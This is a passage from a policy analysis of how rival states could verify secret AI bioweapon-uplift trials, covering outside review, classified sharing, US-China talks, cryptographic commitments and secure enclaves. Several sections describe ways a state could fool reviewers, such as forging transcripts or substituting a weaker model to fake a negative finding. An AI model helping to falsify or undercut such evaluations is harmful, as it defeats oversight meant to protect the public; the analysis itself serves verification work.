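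Still, Anthropic's policy leaves most of these reviews to the company's discretion. It requires a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model could give dangerous help with biology without triggering that requirement. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the trust had not requested one for the company's August 2026 report. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of that report, on misalignment and automated research.

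Anthropic gives its reviewers useful protections. Neither the reviewing organization nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Reviewers working between rival states would need at least that much freedom to publish.

### Two precedents for reviewing dangerous secrets

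In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, to identify the substance independently.

According to the OPCW's public summary of April 12, 2018, its inspectors collected environmental samples, took blood from the three people affected, and sent the samples to OPCW-designated laboratories. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The summary omitted the chemical's name and structure, which the OPCW put in a classified report available to all the treaty's member states, including Russia.

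It is hard to find anyone the report clearly persuaded. More than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the report existed. Two days after the summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical in the samples. The OPCW's director-general replied that this chemical came from a control sample, which the OPCW had prepared to check the laboratories' work. Russia had access to the full report and still rejected Britain's account. But the other member states had the report too, so they didn't have to rely on either government's description of it. The summary covered only the chemistry, not who had carried out the attack.

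The documents in the Libyan case were themselves hazardous because they described how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. Libya had obtained them from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan before it renounced its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) placed the documents under seal, and the United States flew them out of Libya. The IAEA told its board about them in February 2004 without publishing the design. It used experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons to examine the documents, so the examination did not teach the design to anyone new. The agency's other members had to accept those experts' word.

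No major dispute followed, and by September 2008 the IAEA was ready to treat Libya as a routine case. But this is weak evidence for the method, because Libya was confessing. A government has little reason to forge proof of its own illegal program, whereas A might gain from falsely reporting dangerous uplift. The IAEA also warned in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, so sealing one set of papers could not show that there were no other copies.

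Both precedents suggest ways to review an uplift trial. Virologists who can already do the work would learn less from a transcript than other reviewers would, just as weapons experts learned less from the Libyan papers. The Salisbury inspectors' most persuasive step was to collect their own samples instead of relying on Britain's. A trial leaves no single substance to sample, so its reviewers would have to interview the participants and query the model directly.

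### A constructed review of an uplift trial

The hypothetical procedure below combines these precedents with the auditing proposals. No state has agreed to it. It assumes that A and B agreed on the rules before A ran a secret trial.

1. Each state nominates two reviewers, and those four choose a fifth from another country. Between them they need expertise in virology, statistics and the testing of language models. Each state may reject a limited number of nominees without giving a reason.
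2. A places the threat model, protocol, rubric, transcripts and participants' work in a guarded reading room. The reviewers leave their devices outside, use computers with no outside connection, and take no notes or copies away.
3. A gives the reviewers a numbered list of every transcript. Only then does a draw based on public random numbers, like the one that assigned Active Site's participants, decide which transcripts they read. They also read all those of the most successful participants.
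4. Two reviewers regrade participants' work with the full rubric, without knowing the original marks or who had the model. A clerk first removes any wording that would give this away.
5. The reviewers choose participants from the full list and interview them with no official from A present.
6. The reviewers put questions from the sampled transcripts to the model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
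7. The reviewers report their finding in one of several sentences that both states approved before the trial.

A trial may produce more conversations than five people can read, so software would have to help with the third step. Anthropic faced a larger version of this problem after it discovered that contractors had been using its models without the usual biological filters. According to The Next Web, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest were deliberate tests of the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. Reviewers of an uplift trial could use a similar screen, but they should also read some transcripts it did not flag, to find out what it missed. The two states would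 have to agree on the screening model.

Regrading could overturn a close result. Suppose the danger level is a gain of 20 percentage points, and A reports that 30 of 80 participants with the model wrote a feasible plan, compared with 12 of 80 without it. The gain is 37.5 − 15 = 22.5 points. If the reviewers regrade all 160 plans and reject four passes from the first group and one from the second, the gain falls to 32.5 − 13.75 = 18.75 points. Whether both states stop training would depend on those five disputed plans. The rules should therefore state in advance whose grades count and what happens when a result is this close to the danger level.

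Laboratory work would be harder to regrade than written plans because living cells deteriorate. Reviewers could still inspect the instruments' original output files and test any samples that A had frozen.

The reviewers should also judge the trial's design. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this a methodology review and gives the example of checking whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Such a review can also identify tasks that are too hard to reveal moderate help, a suspected flaw in the Beam study. It can't detect mistakes in how the testers ran the trial, so it can't replace the interviews and regrading.

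The reviewers might use the agreed sentences to report that the trial reached the danger level, that it did not, or that the records support neither conclusion. They would state in a separate sentence whether they received everything they requested. Like the OPCW's summary, their finding would answer a narrow question without advising the other state how to respond. Fixing the wording beforehand would also stop A from negotiating a softer phrase after it knew the result.

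Like a published summary, this review would support a positive finding better than a negative one. A few days with the model may be enough to confirm that it gives the helpful answers in the transcripts. To show that nobody could get dangerous help from it, the reviewers would have to try to elicit that help themselves, with enough time and computing power to do it well.

### Ways the review could fail

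B is most likely to be persuaded by reviewers it nominates, but those are the people A would least want to show the files. Virologists with the right knowledge may have worked on B's biodefense program, and A could reasonably suspect them of collecting intelligence. If A rejected them all, B could say that A had chosen its own examiners. A limit on rejections would reduce this problem, but A would have to accept at least one person it distrusted. The choice would be even harder because few people are qualified. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

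Leaks would be harder to undo than a bad appointment. Even specialist evaluators are targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A room without outside connections would prevent such thefts, but reviewers could still remember what they read. A could reduce the damage by dividing the files so that only two reviewers saw the full threat model and the others read the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields already divide material this way. But fewer people could then judge whether the tasks in the transcripts matched the threat.

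Reviewers could gradually come to serve the body they are supposed to check, even without being bribed, a problem known as capture. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that AI companies often set the scope of outside biological testing themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the results. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. For level 3 audits, Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the company under review. A and B could pay into a joint fund and appoint reviewers for a single fixed term.

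That would do little to protect reviewers from pressure by their own governments. B's nominees have to go home afterward, and if B wants to keep training, they may find fault with any positive finding from A. The fifth reviewer could then decide every case, making that person the obvious target for both states' intelligence services.

The rules should also prevent the silent withdrawals that METR's pilot allowed. If the states announced each review when it began, A could not abandon one without B noticing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. A's refusals would then count against its finding, but the reviewers would first have to decide whether A had a genuine safety reason.

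Forged files are the most serious threat to the procedure. A could ask a language model to write hundreds of plausible transcripts, and reviewers drawing at random from a forged collection would see only forgeries. The other steps make this harder because the transcripts would have to match the participants' notebooks, the laboratory's purchase records and the participants' private accounts. If A had invented a positive finding, the model tested in the trial would also have to give the same kind of help when the reviewers questioned it.

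Faking a negative finding would be easier. A could run a genuine trial on a weaker version of its newest model, so the records would be authentic and the model in the reading room would give answers that match them. Level 2 auditors can use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the company released to customers, but a secret model has no public version to compare it with. To detect the substitution, B would need evidence of what A had trained and where, and getting it would require the parts of levels 3 and 4 that did not exist at the start of 2026.

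A split verdict could leave B no better informed. If A's two nominees confirmed the finding, B's two rejected it and the fifth member abstained, B would learn mainly that the nominees had supported their own governments. A nominee's vote against their own government's position would be much stronger evidence. If A claimed to have found danger and one of B's nominees agreed, B would be hearing an unwelcome conclusion from someone it had chosen. The reviewers should therefore publish how each member voted, if they can do so without exposing anyone to retaliation.

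The agreement also has to specify what happens if the reviewers split. If training continued by default, a state could prevent a halt just by keeping its nominees from agreeing. If a split triggered a full halt, a state could force one with a doubtful trial and two loyal reviewers. A short pause for both states while new reviewers examined the files would make either tactic less rewarding, though a state that was behind might still want the delay.

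## Can governments share the files under classification?

Instead of relying on reviewers, State A could show the files directly to State B's officials and bind them to secrecy. Governments already classify dangerous information, which limits it to people who have passed a security check and need it for their work. Inside one country, the threat of prison helps enforce that limit. But A's courts could do little to punish B's officials once they went home, so A would have to rely on B's own interest in keeping the files secret.

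### The channels that exist now

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

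Under these arrangements, a virologist with a clearance at one agency could check an uplift trial that another agency ran. That might well improve the trial, but from B's perspective, one government would still be checking its own work. NIST mentions no plan to show results to foreign governments.

Classified testing has a longer record for nuclear risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. They also worked with the company on software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. A government can therefore keep a test secret and still share a useful product of it. But a rival can learn very little from that software about how dangerous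 the model was.

American testing has since become more secretive. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark to decide which models have hacking abilities that call for government evaluation. The threshold is secret because publishing it could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. Asia Society adds that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the government put the order into effect. If the government treated biological tests the same way, B would not know how much uplift A considered dangerous, so the two states could not base a halt on that threshold.

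The main channel between countries is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network has mostly shared methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul at which members demonstrated testing tools and discussed problems in evaluating AI agents. They also completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation and keeping logs. Individual institutes published essays, including Canada's on what evaluators should disclose. UK AISI mentions no exchange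 of uplift trial results, transcripts or rubrics. Members may share more in private, but a rival would have no reason to assume that they do. The public guidance is more useful to a rival because China, for example, could compare an American trial with it without joining the network.

### What an institute could share with its partners

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the rest of the network. The institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, consensus or other members' capacity. It then asks whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The answers place the information in one of three categories. The right-hand column below extends the scheme to uplift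 trials.

| Category | Thurnherr's examples | Closest parts of an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards; testing software; definitions of AI incidents | Rules for designing and reporting trials |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods; results for released models; risk forecasts | Protocol; elicitation methods; results for a released model |
| Keep from the network for now | Results for models not yet released; access to those models; model weights | Results for a secret model; the chance to question it |

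Leaks are one of the scheme's two main risks, and each added recipient makes them more likely. A leak could expose elicitation methods or create an attention hazard by pointing a competitor or attacker toward research they had not thought promising.

The other risk is that developers stop trusting an institute that shares their secrets too freely. Unless the law compelled them to cooperate, they could withhold information, and the institute might not know what to ask for. CAISI faces this risk because its arrangements with the leading companies are voluntary. If it gave Chinese officials the files of a trial on a Google model, Google might not let it test the next one. Thurnherr notes that the companies' goodwill would matter less if institutes could compel them to cooperate, so a halt agreement would probably need a domestic law requiring developers to hand over trial files.

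A halt would depend mainly on information in the most restricted category. The two states would want to know about a dangerous model before its release, and ideally before anyone trained a stronger one. Thurnherr would keep such results even from friendly institutes in the network, though perhaps not from a few trusted allies. But the scheme is provisional and its categories are broad, and Thurnherr acknowledges that a result's sensitivity depends on its subject and level of detail. A state could accept Thurnherr's reasoning and still tell a rival the size of an effect while withholding the transcripts.

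### Why endorsements from allies add little

A might show the files to its allies and have them announce that they agree with the finding. That could persuade the public, but B would ask what each ally had examined. If the allies had all read files that A selected, the same forgery or omission could have misled them all.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. B thought A equally likely to be honest or strategic, and put the chance of danger at 0.44 after A announced it. Suppose four allies review the announcement, each has an even chance of catching a strategic state's false alarm, and they never block any other announcement. The results depend on whether they make the same mistakes:

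- If the allies' chances are independent, one false alarm in 16 gets past all four, or about 44 of the 700. B's belief rises to 585 ÷ (585 + 35 + 44) = 0.88.
- If a forgery that fools one ally fools them all, half the false alarms get through. B's belief rises only to 0.60, exactly as it would with a single ally.

Real reviews would fall somewhere in between, since one country's virologists might notice a problem that another's missed. Allies would add more if they gathered some evidence of their own, for example by questioning the model. Thurnherr similarly warns that too much sharing in research could produce a "monoculture" in which institutes stop checking one another's results.

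Even independent allies may want the same outcome as A, so B may discount their endorsement. Britain's allies backed it over the Salisbury poisoning, but Russia did not change its position. An ally that publicly refused to endorse A's finding would tell B much more, but allies usually have reason to keep such disagreements private.

### What a rival state would learn from the files

The case for withholding transcripts rests largely on what they could teach a novice or a small group, not a rival state with its own virologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that states may get less relative uplift from AI because they are already highly capable, and that experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new competence. B's scientists would learn little biology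 from transcripts of a chatbot trying to teach a beginner to keep cells alive.

That makes it safer to show B the transcripts of a novice trial than to publish them, but it doesn't make every trial safe to share. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to a state, which can combine it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories. If experts in a trial used a model to solve a problem they had previously failed to solve, B's experts might learn the solution from the transcripts.

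Sharing the files from a novice trial would probably reveal more of A's knowledge about AI than about biology. B could use A's elicitation methods to get better performance from its own models, perhaps in fields unrelated to biology. If the files described a way around the safeguards on a released model, B could exploit it until the developer fixed the safeguards. The results would also show B in detail how capable A's newest model was.

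The transcripts could also be used for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns". China called the accusation groundless. A single trial probably produces too few conversations to help much, but those conversations might come from an unreleased model with its filters off that B could not otherwise query.

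Sharing the files also gives attackers a second copy to steal, and A can't inspect B's security. B has a reason to be careful with the biological content, since an outbreak could reach its own population. Asia Society considers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse perhaps the most tractable early subject for US-China technical exchange, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread to others. B has less reason to protect A's commercial secrets, which it might be glad to pass to its own companies.

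A positive finding is easier to share than a negative one because A could reveal biological secrets without revealing its AI secrets. Weak elicitation can't explain a large effect, so A could show B's virologists the protocol, rubric and transcripts in a guarded room and withhold its elicitation methods. To judge a negative finding, B would need to see those methods, which A has most reason to protect.

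B would also want to check the transcripts against the model, but current politics make that very difficult. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a model's safety properly without access to it. Asia Society explains that in Washington this can sound like a demand for sensitive technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos. In June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its newest models. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but as of July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

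### Giving the files to an international body

A might be more willing to give the files to an international organization than to B. In their 2019 article *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied when states share sensitive intelligence with such organizations. A government often knows that another state is breaking international rules and wants to say so but fears exposing the spy or satellite that supplied the evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organization can resolve this dilemma if it can analyze the intelligence and act on it without letting it circulate.

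Research on the International Atomic Energy Agency found that states shared more intelligence with it after it improved its protection of intelligence in the 1990s, following the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. But the agency gained stronger inspection powers in the same decade, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to secrecy. It is easier to accept the finding that states share more when they expect an organization to keep their secrets.

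Uplift trials differ from this case because A would be sharing evidence about its own model. When a government reports a suspicious building in another country, inspectors can ask to visit it. A body that received A's trial files would need a similar way to check them, such as interviewing participants, because otherwise it would have only A's own account.

A's motives would also depend on the result. After a positive finding, A has a reason to share because, much like a state that reports a violation, it wants B to act. After a negative finding, it wants to be left alone and might share nothing unless the agreement required it. Carnegie and Carson themselves warn that confidential sharing gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. A state that chooses which files to submit can steer the body's conclusions without lying.

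### The failed plan to share bird flu research

In 2011 and 2012, scientists and officials tried to share dangerous biological research only with selected readers, but they gave up within months. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. US officials planned a system to give the missing methods to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

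Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the sensitive details of two H5N1 bird flu papers with only selected people. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts discussed who would hold the details and who would qualify to see them. They concluded that the legal issues were too complex to resolve quickly and that redaction was not viable for the two papers. One complication was that American export rules generally exempt openly published research but may apply to details sent only to selected foreigners. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, to obtain an export license before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

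In March the advisory board reconsidered and supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. The journals published both that spring, including their methods. The board changed its mind partly because there was no sharing system, and partly because it had received new information about the risks and benefits.

Two governments would have an easier task in some ways than the officials who drew up the H5N1 plan in 2012. That plan had to serve laboratories and health agencies in many countries, while A and B could each name a handful of readers. They could also agree on those readers, the export licenses and the storage rules before a trial began. The 2012 officials had to write their rules after two papers were finished and many people already knew roughly what was in them. But their intended readers were mostly colleagues working against the same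 disease. A and B would be sharing files with people they suspected of spying, and they could not publish the files in full if the arrangement failed.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to a halt, have only recently resumed talking about AI. They had held one official meeting on it, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. Asia Society instead describes the American delegation as generalists from the White House and the State Department. The channel lapsed after the change of US administration.

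The United States and China resumed talks devoted to AI in September 2026, the first of President Trump's second term, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. On September 20, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that days later, at a summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

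The channel's scope was still unclear two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose a channel of this kind and define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A positive uplift finding might not qualify, because a trial on harmless material endangers nobody. Theft of the model would fit their definition, but a report that the model had become dangerous probably would not. They also want the channel to carry only factual technical information and to exclude intelligence exchange, which would rule out most of the files.

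Earlier hotlines give little reason to expect an AI channel to work well in a crisis. Beijing did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan Island in 2001. The two countries' defense line requires 48 hours' notice of a call. Karson and Koh recommend housing the AI channel in civilian agencies and using it routinely between emergencies, so that neither side has to learn the procedure during a crisis. Routine use would suit trial results, because a finding that took months to produce can usually wait for a scheduled meeting.

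On November 10, Bessent said that the United States expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean sharing test methods, which falls far short of sharing results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the AI agreement Bessent announced afterward concerned human involvement in military decisions. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

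### A modest exchange or something more

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing before the September agreement, want a modest dialogue in which technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, including help with biological weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions or discuss export controls. Each would adopt the safeguards it found useful for its own reasons. They might agree on red lines later, once the meetings had restored some trust.

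Others think the two governments should seek more ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including one on biosecurity. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years. It would include technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight above them, and narrow confidence-building measures that might begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

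All of these plans face an institutional problem. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test models. CAISI can only make recommendations. Its closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its member institutes do. If CAISI wanted to hand over a classified trial file, it is not obvious who in Beijing could both understand it and act on it.

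The modest approach is more achievable and would have some value for trials, because experts who had compared protocols and grading methods for a year could better judge each other's summaries. But MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject an arrangement in which one side restrains its AI development only because the other does, and a conditional halt is such an arrangement. Technical meetings could prepare for a halt, but the two governments would still have to negotiate one.

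The two governments could also use the meetings to practice handling files. They could begin with a trial that used harmless tasks and models already on the market, and have a few named experts from each side read the transcripts under the rules they would later apply to a secret trial. A leak would do limited damage, and the governments would find out whether their export licenses, reading rooms and lists of readers worked before relying on them to protect a dangerous result.

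## Can cryptography prove a result without revealing it?

Outside reviewers and foreign officials have to read State A's files before they can vouch for them, and they may remember or leak what they read. Cryptographers can prove some statements without showing anyone the evidence. Arms control researchers have applied these methods to a similar problem, in which an inspector must confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design.

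### Proving that a warhead is genuine

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow counted missiles and bombers, which are easier to observe than warheads. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need a way to detect fakes. Engineers first proposed "information barriers," machines that take revealing measurements, keep them hidden and display only a green or red light. But the warhead's owner has to be sure the machine doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure the owner hasn't rigged it.

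In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed verifying warheads without ever recording the revealing measurement. They used a zero-knowledge protocol, which convinces someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information.

The three had explained the idea with marbles two years earlier, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If Alice had rigged one pair, he would miss it one time in ten. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If he finds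 842 marbles in both, he knows the bags were equal, but not whether they held 30 marbles each or 300.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles:

1. The inspector obtains a reference warhead that is certainly genuine, for example by picking one from a deployed missile.
2. The owner privately prepares two sets of detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles and contain no electronics. Each detector starts with as many bubbles as the genuine warhead would prevent from forming at that position. If the agreed total is 1,000 and the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400, the detector starts with 600.
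3. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under inspection.
4. Both sides expose the warheads to the same number of neutrons and count the bubbles. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, the count it would show if nothing had stood in the way. A fake that lets through enough for 550 leaves 1,150.

The owner could prepare one set to match a fake, but the inspector might use that set on the genuine warhead, which would expose the fraud. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

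In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on steel and aluminum cubes hidden under a cover. The correct arrangement produced the expected flat counts, and three altered arrangements were clearly distinguishable from it. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminum, was harder to distinguish (P = 0.013), and they would have needed more rounds to be sure.

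*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler barrier built from about 500 electronic parts, each large enough to check individually. It distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by six standard deviations while displaying only neutron counts. The team placed a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to represent a mask that would stop inspectors from working out a warhead's composition from those counts. They have not yet tested the device against fakes with a different shape. No state has yet tried to confirm under an agreement that another has dismantled its warheads, so the evidence for these methods comes only from laboratories.

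### Committing to a trial's records

A trial consists mostly of files, and a cryptographic commitment can fix a file's contents without revealing them. State A runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A also adds a secret random string to the file before hashing it. Without the string, State B could guess the contents of a short file. If the file held only a mark from 0 to 100, B could compute the codes for all 101 possible marks and see which one matched.

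For an uplift trial, A could publish codes on this schedule:

- **Before recruitment:** the protocol, the rubric and the analysis plan.
- **Before random assignment:** the list of participants.
- **At the end of each session:** every transcript, with the previous code included in the calculation of the next.
- **Before anyone learns who had the model:** the graders' marks.

Because the codes are linked, A can't later insert, remove or reorder a transcript without breaking the chain. B should save each code when it arrives so that B doesn't have to trust A's record of the dates.

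*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) presents a system like this for tracking warheads. Whenever a state moved or repaired a warhead, it would send its rival a code for the new entry in that warhead's record. The rival could later ask to see selected parts of the entry, such as the location, while the rest stayed hidden. Because the United States and Russia don't trust each other's hash functions, the system runs every entry through one from each country, and a forger would have to defeat both. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. Each code took about a sixth of a second to compute, so computing time would not be an obstacle for a trial.

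The system also includes digital zero-knowledge proofs that each entry follows the treaty's rules. Producing a proof took about 33 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. A could use the same technique to prove that its published effect follows from the committed marks and analysis plan, without revealing anyone's marks.

Commitments would make it much harder for A to rewrite a rubric after seeing the results. They should still allow honest corrections, such as the lower pass mark in the Active Site trial. A could publish a code for the amended document and the reason for the change, and B would know when the change happened. B would still have to trust A's claim that nobody had looked at the results before making the change.

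A could also cheat by committing to five analysis plans and later opening only the one that gave the answer it wanted. The agreement should therefore allow one plan per trial and require A to account for every code it publishes. If A abandoned a registered trial, B would see the codes stop. But A could still run an unregistered trial, which would produce no codes for B to see.

### What a random sample of transcripts can detect

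B's reviewers may not be allowed to read every transcript. If A altered 10% of the transcripts after publishing their codes, a reviewer who opens 20 at random has about an 88% chance of opening at least one altered transcript, since the chance that all 20 are unaltered is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of opening an altered one is slightly higher in a small collection, because the reviewer never draws the same transcript twice.

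| Share altered | Chance that 20 transcripts include an altered one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Small alterations can matter, as in the earlier example of a review, where five disputed plans out of 160 decided whether both states had to stop training. A reviewer who opened 20 of those 160 plans at random would have only about an even chance of finding at least one of the five. Opening all the work of the most successful participants would help if A had turned failures into passes.

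To detect an alteration, the reviewer needs the complete file, its secret random string, the agreed hash function and B's own copy of the original code. If the code computed from the file doesn't match B's copy, the file has changed. The reviewer doesn't need to know any biology to check this. As in the earlier review procedure, public random numbers should determine the sample only after A has published the codes. If A refuses to open a chosen transcript or claims to have lost the random string, the reviewer should count that transcript as altered.

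A could avoid the limits of sampling by letting a computer that both states trust check every code without displaying the files. The check would still detect only changes made after commitment. If A altered a transcript before computing its code, the code would match, and the reviewer could discover the alteration only by comparing the transcript with something A didn't control, such as the participant's own account.

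### What a trusted execution environment could show

A cryptographic commitment can show that a transcript hasn't been changed since it was committed, but not which model wrote the answers. A digital zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that, but *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than its own approach, which relies on special hardware.

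A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can show which program it ran while keeping the data hidden. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. As software loads, the chip computes the software's hash and signs it with a key derived from that secret. The signed statement is called an attestation, and anyone can check its signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The chip also encrypts its working memory, so the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. Two parties who distrust each other can each check the attestation before sending in their secret data.

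In an uplift trial, the sealed environment could attest that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer to a particular question, and that an agreed grading program scored the committed answers. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ties the hashes of a model, a test program and its questions to the published score. They ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three standard tests. Generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They had to compress the model to fit, and its accuracy on one test was 51%, compared with 59% uncompressed. Testing a compressed model could therefore make a finding of no uplift more reassuring than it should be.

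Newer graphics processors have a sealed mode that removes most of the overhead. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest writing and approving the code.

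*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first double-blind test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, some about chemical and biological hazards, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the model and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

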